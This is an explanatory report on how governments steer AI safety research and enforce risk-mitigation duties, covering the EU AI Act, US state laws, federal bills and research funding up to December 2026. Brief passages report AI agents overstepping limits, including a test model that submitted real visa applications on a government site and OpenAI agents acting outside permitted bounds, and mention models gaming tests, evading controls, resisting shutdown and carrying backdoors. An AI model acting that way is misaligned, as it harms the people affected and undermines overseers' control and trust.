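# Government steers on AI safety research and binding risk-mitigation requirements: what can be enforced

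## What is the difference between steering research and requiring risk mitigation?

Governments try to make artificial intelligence safer in two main ways. They pass laws that require companies building AI systems to reduce the risk of harm, and they fine those that don't. They also try to steer research and investment towards safety through national plans, memos to agencies, funding calls and promises negotiated with companies, none of which carry a penalty. The European Union's AI Act is an example of the first approach. The US federal government has kept mostly to the second.

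A *steer* is a government statement of what research or investment it wants, with no legal penalty for ignoring it. A *binding requirement* is a legal duty on a named class of actors, backed by a sanction. *Risk mitigation* means measures that make harm from a given AI system less likely or less severe, while *safety research* is work to find out how AI systems fail and how to prevent it. A company that adds a filter to make its chatbot refuse questions about nerve agents is mitigating a risk. A team that studies why such filters fail is doing safety research. Steers mostly concern research and binding requirements mostly concern mitigation, but a ministry can also ask a company to install a safeguard, and a parliament could order one to fund research.

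*Enforceability* is how far an authority can detect that someone has ignored a demand and then impose a consequence that changes behaviour. Five questions test for it:

1. Whom does the demand address?
2. What must they do?
3. How could anyone tell whether they had done it?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows if they fail?

### The AI Action Plan and Article 55

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, includes a recommendation to invest in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it produces a particular output. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* describes the most advanced systems as still being "black boxes" in this respect. Control means limiting what a system can do so that it causes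 little harm even when it misbehaves. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone feeds it inputs designed to break it. The White House's stated reason for its interest was that officials cannot easily rely on unpredictable systems in defence, or anywhere else that lives are at stake.

The item recommends three actions, none of them assigned to companies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is to lead a technology programme with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. The government is to prioritise the three fields in its next research and development strategy. Several departments, with academic partners, are to organise a hackathon at which researchers from American universities test AI systems for weaknesses. AGORA's editors label the plan in their database entry, *2025 AI Action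 Plan* (2025), as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. The plan's introduction, which the think tank CNAS reprints with staff comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), describes goals for "near-term execution by the Federal government".

Outsiders can only partly tell whether the agencies did what the White House asked. The start of a programme is easy to confirm, and DARPA (2026) cites the item as the basis for its AI Forge programme. "Fundamental advancements" in interpretability are much harder to measure, and the item sets no budget or deadline. The rest of the plan has similar gaps. AEI, a Washington think tank, counted roughly a third of the recommended actions without a lead agency, and found no timelines or clear sign of new funding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the plan's key proposals are only proposals, and that they stay within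 the tools of the federal government. President Trump signed three executive orders at the plan's launch to put parts of it into effect, but they dealt with data-centre permits, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, liked several of the recommendations but thought the plan's value would depend on later orders and agency action.

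Nobody has the job of checking whether the interpretability item is carried out, and it sets no consequence for failure. An agency head who ignored it would have to answer to the president, but a company would not answer to anyone.

The answers to all five questions are different for Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The European Commission explains this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. In *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but that threshold is under review. Models with systemic risk are roughly what policy writers call frontier models, although each law defines the models it covers in its own way. *From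 Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains them.

The article sets out four duties, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces in full. A provider must:

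- evaluate its model by methods that reflect the state of the art, which includes attacking the model on purpose to find weaknesses, and document that testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at the level of the Union;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

A provider may follow an approved code of practice to show that it complies. A provider that follows neither a code nor a European harmonised standard must itself demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

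Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains that only the Commission supervises compliance, through its AI Office, and that a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a model it suspects of posing systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same fines apply to a provider that withholds documents, supplies misleading information or refuses the Commission access to a model for evaluation. This is sensible, because a provider could otherwise reduce its chance of being caught, without risking a fine, by ignoring the Commission's requests.

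Article 55 is still weak on the third question, because words such as "adequate" and "state of the art" leave a lot of room for argument. Schuett and colleagues write that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Most of Article 55 is closer to broad principles. A company can therefore be under a legal duty, backed by a large fine, and both it and the regulator may be unsure whether it has met that duty.

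### "Steer" as an official term

In each Parliament, the UK government (2025) publishes a formal "strategic steer" to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's competition regulator, which is independent of ministers. The government has done so since the CMA was created in 2014. Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government's 2025 Strategic Priorities for the CMA* describes the steer as a non-binding ministerial statement of priorities.

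The UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025) uses different verbs for legal duties and ministers' preferences, though it never uses the word "non-binding". The CMA "must" exercise its statutory functions properly and independently, as statutes already require, and "should" give "appropriate consideration" to interventions that favour growth and investment. According to the *Consultation outcome* (2025), the government added the phrase about independence after respondents asked ministers to confirm that the regulator was independent.

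Ministers also asked the CMA to report each year on how it had applied the steer, and promised to add reporting requirements to the framework document that governs the government's relationship with the CMA. The UK government and the CMA agreed that document in July 2026. It confers no legal powers or responsibilities, but both sides agree to operate within its terms.

The steer was a request with no legal force, but it seems to have had some effect. In the CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026), the regulator's leaders describe their new strategy as in keeping with the steer. Hobson, Caro and Pyrtek (2026), in *CMA's 5-Point Plan Signals Shift in Enforcement Priorities*, contrast the new objectives with earlier plans, which put more weight on digital competition, complex merger reviews and sustainability. They attribute the shift partly to the steer and partly to a new digital markets law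 that came into force around the same time.

Ministers also had power over the CMA's leadership, and earlier in 2025 the government had moved to replace its chair. *UK government emphasises CMA's independence while steering it to support UK growth*, a commentary by A&O Shearman, connects the extra language on independence to the worries that followed. After that, the regulator will probably read "should" with some care. Ministers have no such power over the chief executive of an AI company.

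### Degrees of force

Between a polite request and a fine there are several intermediate forms, and most of them appear in the documents above.

| Form | Example | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| "Should consider" | The UK government wants the CMA to consider pro-growth interventions | Nothing in law; possibly the displeasure of ministers |
| Duty to have regard | Under Article 101 the European Commission must have regard to the nature, gravity and duration of a breach when it sets a fine | The Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine |
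| Comply or explain | The UK government promises to accept the CMA's market recommendations, or to explain a refusal, within 90 days | Public criticism |
| Condition of funding | The Action Plan would require institutions with federal research grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, as CSET reports | Potentially, the grant |
| Statutory duty with fines | Article 55, in the copy from Mishcon de Reya | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

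Where a demand belongs in the table depends on its legal basis as well as its wording. In practice, the steer belongs in the first row, although Greenberg Traurig's lawyers write that ministers expect the CMA to "have regard to" it, which sounds like the second. A duty to have regard gets its force from a statute, and the steer itself creates no such duty. Under such a duty, the decision-maker must weigh the listed factors and risks losing in court if it never considers them, but it may still decide against them.

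Comply-or-explain arrangements also vary in strictness. In the British example, the government made the promise to its own regulator, and only the public judges whether an explanation is good enough. Article 55 is stricter because a company that stays outside the code of practice must satisfy the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

*Conditionality* makes money, contracts or access depend on doing what the government asks. An organisation that takes no federal grants can ignore a grant condition. Elsewhere in the Action Plan, the White House recommended that agencies contract only with large language model developers who keep their systems free of "top-down ideological bias", and that they limit AI funding for states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective. It put no comparable condition on anyone for interpretability or robustness, choosing instead to offer research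 money.

One document can also bind some organizations more than others. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of the cybersecurity framework that the US standards agency NIST issued as voluntary guidance in 2014. In 2016, federal officials reorganized their annual security audits of agencies around the framework's categories. The following year, an executive order and a memo from the White House budget office gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying it. Agencies complied, since those that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. The framework is still voluntary for private companies that run critical infrastructure, but many adopted it, partly because government audits and contracts were by then based on it.

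The AI Action Plan also binds agencies but not companies, though without the budget threat. It binds agencies politically, because their heads serve a president who has told them what he wants. An executive order can be no more binding on companies than a plan. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a federal review of unreleased frontier models, which companies may submit up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and Liu notes that companies face no enforceable penalty for not taking part. A company that takes part, or publicly says it will, makes a *voluntary commitment*, a promise that no law obliges it to keep.

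### How large a penalty has to be

Take a firm that cares only about money. It will comply with a rule when the penalty it can expect for breaking the rule is at least as large as what it saves by breaking it:

*p* × *F* ≥ *S*

Here *p* is the probability of detection, *F* is the penalty and *S* is the saving. Suppose a frontier developer can save $500 million by skipping a set of safety tests, and the authority has a 20 per cent chance of catching it. The penalty then has to be at least $500 million ÷ 0.2, or $2.5 billion. With a fine of $1 billion, the expected penalty would be only $200 million, and the company would gain $300 million on average by skipping the tests.

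The probability *p* has to account for every step between the breach and the payment. If the regulator notices half of all breaches and can prove its case in 40 per cent of those, *p* is 20 per cent before any appeal.

The same calculation can be made with the EU's ceiling of 3 per cent of yearly turnover, with all amounts in one currency. A fine of 2.5 billion is possible only if the company's turnover is above about 83 billion. A company with a turnover of 20 billion faces at most 600 million, so the Commission would need an 83 per cent chance of catching it to make a saving of 500 million unattractive. A young company with a turnover of 1 billion faces at most 30 million, which is less than it saves even if it is certain to be caught. The ceiling depends on revenue, while the cost of safety work depends more on how large and advanced the company's models are, so for a new developer that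 cost can far exceed the maximum fine.

For a steer, *F* is zero, so the expected penalty is zero whatever the chance of detection, and closer monitoring alone makes no difference. A company's reasons to follow a steer must come from outside the formula. One is reputation, which Liu regards, along with public scrutiny, as the only official pressure behind Executive Order 14409. Another is staff, because a company that neglects safety may lose researchers who care about it and are expensive to replace. A third is liability, because people harmed by a product can sue. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah have used liability to give organisations a reason to follow voluntary standards, by offering a defence against data-breach lawsuits to those whose security programmes follow a recognised standard such as the NIST framework.

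These losses can be added to the expected fine on the left-hand side. If skipping the tests would also cost the developer an expected $200 million in lost customers, departures and damages, the expected fine has to cover only the remaining $300 million, so at a 20 per cent chance of detection a fine of $1.5 billion is enough. But the government has little control over the size of those losses, and much of the damage to reputation depends on someone outside the company finding out that it skipped the tests.

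## What do the binding rules on AI risk require, and do they reach research?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed binding rules for the developers of the most advanced AI models. Developers must test their models, report accidents and write down how they manage severe risks. Illinois also requires them to pay an outside auditor. None of the four laws requires safety research, but some of the duties could still lead a company to do it, because today's methods may not be enough to meet them.

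### What the four laws require

The EU's rules are the oldest and the broadest. The four duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025 to models above the Act's computing threshold. The Commission can also designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*). It expects providers to address harms including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

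Most large providers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not a signatory, and X accepted just one chapter, the one on safety and security. That chapter requires a signatory to write a safety framework, set criteria in advance for how much systemic risk it will accept, and proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The signatory must also give the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market.

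California's SB 53 is narrower. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as following SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Developers of the most advanced models must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and comply with new whistleblower protections. The law also covers unreleased models. According to the official digest in the California Legislature's text of the act, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, through a confidential channel. This matters because a company may use its most capable model for months before outsiders know it exists.

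New York weakened its RAISE Act before finalizing it. According to Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that negotiators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They also cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a developer now risks $1 million for its first violation and $3 million for any later one. Large developers must pay a levy-like charge that funds oversight rather than research.

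Illinois went furthest in checking developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the developer must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

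Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws are similar enough to work as a national standard in practice, since developers will operate in all three states. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, lists the fines under the Illinois act and notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Supervisor | Maximum fine | Start |
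|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, or that the Commission designates | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general seeks penalties | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
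| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers above the same revenue threshold | Office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, in terms close to California's | Emergency management agency receives reports; attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |

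The state fines are very small for the companies they cover. A $1 million fine would take 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue from a developer with revenue of $500 million, which is about the smallest that counts as large. By the deterrence condition in the previous section, such a fine cannot by itself deter a violation that saves the company more than $1 million, even if the state catches every violation. If the state laws change what companies do, it is probably because a public finding of a breach would embarrass them.

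### Duties that might lead to research

None of the four duties in Article 55 is to do or fund research. SB 53 doesn't require companies to do research either. The Illinois duties listed in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* cover frameworks, transparency reports, audits and incident reports, but not research. MultiState's list for New York is shorter and doesn't include research either.

Article 55's evaluation clause comes closest to requiring research. It requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*. Suppose the best available methods detect about half the cases in which a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. A provider that runs those methods properly and documents the results has a good argument that it has met the clause without inventing a better method.

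The clause forces a lagging company to adopt what others have discovered. Adoption can take some research, because a technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, but someone else has to fund the original discovery. The clause also slightly discourages companies from publishing better tests, since a better test may raise the standard they must meet.

The duty to mitigate risk could reach further into research, at least for companies that signed the Code. Suppose a provider's framework allows it to release a model only if it can rule out that the model is deceiving its testers. If its best test works only half the time, the provider would have to hold the model back or find a better test. With billions of dollars at stake, it would have a strong reason to pay for the research. This would be a *technology-forcing rule*, a binding standard deliberately set beyond what existing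 technology can meet so that firms must do the research to comply.

In practice, the signatory writes its own acceptance criteria and can choose ones that today's tests satisfy. The Commission could object that the criteria are too weak, but it would then have to argue over a question researchers haven't settled, against a signatory that knows far more about the model.

California's law has a similar gap. The state can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A promise in the framework to fund interpretability research might therefore become enforceable, so a cautious legal department would leave it out.

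The other provisions only encourage research. The preamble to the Code's safety chapter says the chapter should encourage providers to advance the state of the art in AI safety, but no commitment in the chapter specifies how much work they must do. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the law calls for a public computing cluster. Outside researchers might use the cluster to study safety, but the state is responsible for planning it, and companies need not contribute to it.

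### Reports and audits are easier to check

Legislators had a practical reason to prefer documents and deadlines, because violations are easier to prove. Under the Illinois rule, the 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The attorney general can build most of a case for late reporting by comparing that time with the time the agency received the report. Investigators would find the first in the developer's internal messages and logs, and the agency would already have the second.

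Auditors can also check specific commitments. If a company promises in its framework to run a particular test before every release, the auditor can ask for the results and check whether they predate the release. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries in transparency reports, which Morrison Foerster links to making claims about models easier to verify. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work as intended.

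Research effort is much harder to verify. If a law required a developer to spend 5 per cent of its research budget on safety, the company could count its work on making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably. That work may well make the chatbot safer, but the company would have done it anyway to sell the product. An inspector would have to judge the purpose of each project, usually with less expertise than the people who ran it. Judging projects by their results would be no better, because good research often fails and a regulator who punished failure would drive companies towards easy questions.

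Even duties that can be checked have gaps. An auditor in Illinois will examine whether a developer complies with the act's framework requirements, but a developer could pass with a framework too weak to prevent an accident. Incident reports depend on the developer noticing the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Anthropic disclosed this in October. Under a 72-hour rule, the clock would not have started until the company knew what its model had done.

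### Japan and South Korea

A statute does not always create binding requirements. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mostly steers. It makes the government responsible for promoting AI research, development and use under a national plan, and it directs businesses to cooperate with government policy. Ministries can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance or advice. The act has no fines, so a company that ignored the advice would face no legal penalty unless it also broke another law, such as the one on personal data.

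South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also promotes the industry, but it adds duties and fines. Developers of systems above a computing threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and businesses must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. The science ministry can order a company to correct a breach, which matters far more to a frontier developer than the maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

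The research provisions in these two laws apply to the state. The Korean act, for example, lets the science minister run an institute for AI safety research. A company in either country can comply with that country's AI law without employing any safety researchers.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission could not investigate or fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. Its first formal contact with them came later that month, when the AI Office sent requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One dealt with safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers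 of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks on compliance. The AI Office does not seem to have asked any company how much safety research it did.

Lawyers describe the requests differently. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". For some AI systems under the Act, a company has no obligation to answer a "simple" request. The title probably makes little difference here, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose model that withholds requested information.

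The Commission's tone hardened in September, after OpenAI's agents had acted outside their permitted limits. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public over specific incidents. A large provider would lose its European sales of a recalled model, which could be a much bigger loss than the fine.

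The Commission is also trying to depend less on what companies tell it. It is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission's scientific panel has 60 members, and that people can report suspected breaches through new complaint and whistleblower tools. These tools should make detection more likely, because a breach known only to a company's staff stays hidden unless one of them reports it.

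The Commission seems not to have imposed a fine or ordered a recall under these rules by early December. Four months is a short time to investigate a large company, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence about whether the Commission will use its powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged it to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission has been willing to fine American technology companies under other laws. In July, it announced fines of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A fine against an American AI developer would probably bring a similar threat.

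European legislators have also delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, Help Net Security reports. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. Of the three US state laws, only California's was in force during 2026, and no penalty under it appears to have become public.

The federal government has begun to use the language of binding rules without a statute behind it. After Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. The day after the appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.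 The White House's disclosure requirement remains a steer unless Congress or an existing law supplies a penalty.

### The federal bills after the November elections

Congress had not passed any of its frontier AI bills by the start of December 2026. Most of the House's work on them stems from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. It would have required audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A developer that stayed in breach for a year could owe up to $365 million for one violation. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

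Its sponsors split the draft up because up to eight committees could claim jurisdiction over it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills containing most of the package passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would require frameworks, incident reports and reviews by independent verification organisations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill had eleven co-sponsors from both parties in November and would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

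The FRONTIER Act would rely heavily on rules written by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Strict requirements could force research in the way described above, while lax ones would leave companies the freedom they have under the Code. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office for this work in a single line of its definitions section.

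None of these bills clearly requires companies to do research. Under the June draft, CAISI, the Commerce Department unit from the AI Action Plan, would have written voluntary guidelines on subjects including interpretability, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), as introduced, defines a company's "AI-related development expenditures" to include training, security and evaluation. These all count towards one total, which would not show how much the company spent on safety.

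A third, narrower proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, seems to be the House bill of 25 June covered in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers would have seven days to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department and could face fines of up to $2 million, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов'язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). Reportable incidents would include a model's attempts to evade controls or resist a shutdown. Crowell & Moring's post-election survey of frontier safety proposals does not include the bill, which has probably stalled.

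The Senate made less progress. Its bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by September, before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Trahan has since begun to rewrite the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her outline of 19 November would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does, but she had not published a new text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models. Auditors would then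 examine the part of a company's research that develops more capable models, but the company could satisfy them without starting any safety research.

Other members want stronger powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If future systems learned to resist a shutdown, keeping that ability might well require new research. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside such a test. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review covered models before release, extendable by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA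 Resources* contrasts it with the voluntary reviews under the president's June order. Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities will be more willing to regulate AI companies, but they are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

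## How far can a government direct the research it pays for?

None of these laws requires companies to do safety research, so a government that wants more of it usually has to pay for it. Paying gives the government much more control than it has over a company's own projects, because it can choose what to fund and can stop the funding. But in the United States, a president's research priority has to get past the White House budget office, an agency, Congress, a programme manager and a university before anyone works on it, and people at every stage can weaken or drop it.

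### How a priority becomes a grant

| Stage | Who can change or drop the priority | What those above can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| White House plan | The president and his advisers | Congress can pass a law that overrides the plan |
| Yearly research memo | The directors of the White House science and budget offices | The president can overrule or dismiss them |
| Agency budget request | The head of the agency | The budget office can reject or rewrite the request |
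| Appropriation | Congress | The president can veto the bill, but cannot add money to it |
| Funding call | Programme managers | Agency heads can refuse approval; Congress can reserve money for a purpose |
| Grant terms | Grant officers, and universities that decline to apply | The agency can set standard terms |
| Research | The researchers | The agency can stop payments or refuse the next grant |

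Most of these tools work better for stopping research than for starting it. For example, the budget office can remove a request for interpretability research, but it cannot make Congress fund that research.

The AI Action Plan belongs in the first row. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting and oversees the implementation, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing briefing. The committee's staff write that the plan "advises" the agencies named in its interpretability item, which is accurate because OSTP does not control those agencies' budgets.

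### The two research memos

Each year the directors of OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, send agencies a memo on research priorities for the budget they are about to prepare. The first memo after the Action Plan, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), like the plan, included safety research. It listed "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" among the areas agencies should emphasise, along with robustness against attack and better methods of evaluating AI.

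The next memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), came out on 21 July 2026 and no longer included AI safety research. It discusses AI at length over its fourteen pages, but nearly all of that discussion is about using AI to do other science. Its main AI priority is the Genesis Mission, a programme from November 2025 that aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The memo does call for work on the mathematics of "optimization and control", but this is an old branch of engineering that has little to do with stopping an AI agent from misbehaving.

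It is unclear whether the omission was deliberate. Kratsios and Vought write that the Genesis Mission avoids "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant", and they may think interpretability is one of those subfields. DARPA, by contrast, considers the research problems on its own list underfunded because they have no immediate commercial payoff. An agency that wanted money for interpretability could still cite the memo in support, because Kratsios and Vought also want agencies to prioritise work that industry is unlikely to do by itself.

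The memo doesn't require agencies to follow any of these priorities. They are for agencies "to consider, as appropriate", and agencies "should account for this guidance, as appropriate" in their budget submissions. This wording is about as weak as the British steer to the competition regulator, although agency heads know that OMB reviews every submission.

The memo's firmest requirement is that agencies with at least $3 billion in research funding "shall submit" an action plan within 90 days, by 19 October 2026. Each plan must name specific actions, timelines and responsible offices. But the plans cover only the memo's advice on how to fund research, such as longer grants, faster reviews and more prizes. Kratsios and Vought expressly exclude budget priorities, so an agency can meet the requirement in full without funding any AI safety research.

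### What Congress paid for

The day after he signed the memo, Kratsios told the House Science Committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the centre struggles to recruit testing experts who could earn far more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Meanwhile, the Action Plan had given the centre many new tasks.

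A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings CAISI's money for the year to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would authorise $20 million a year, which appropriators would still have to provide in a separate law. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources blame a House rule that stops a bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million.

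Kratsios acknowledged at the same hearing that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). An agency that wants to start a safety programme will then have to take the money from something else, which is difficult to do for a field that has just dropped out of the yearly memo.

### What happened to the interpretability item

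The Action Plan's interpretability item led to a programme called AI Forge. DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI held a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. On 1 June, DARPA announced the programme and asked universities to express interest. DARPA reports nearly 130 responses on its *AI Forge* web page.

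DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's guide for applicants, sets out fifteen research challenges, five for each of the plan's three fields. Several are central problems in AI safety. One is to design tests that a capable model cannot game by detecting that it is being tested. Another is to build a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what an AI agent can do, on the assumption that the agent may have learned goals its operator didn't intend. A third is to protect models from backdoors that an attacker plants in their training data.

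The agencies also changed the request when they turned it into a funding call. The White House wanted fundamental advances, while DARPA wants "operational interpretability", meaning tools that help a military operator predict and explain what a system will do. DARPA also included, under interpretability, a challenge on how to evaluate AI systems that make scientific discoveries, which fits the Genesis Mission at least as well. It holds that the benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, so it asks researchers how to make such systems secure, not whether the military should use them. These choices are reasonable for a defence agency, but they are narrower than a general request to make AI safe.

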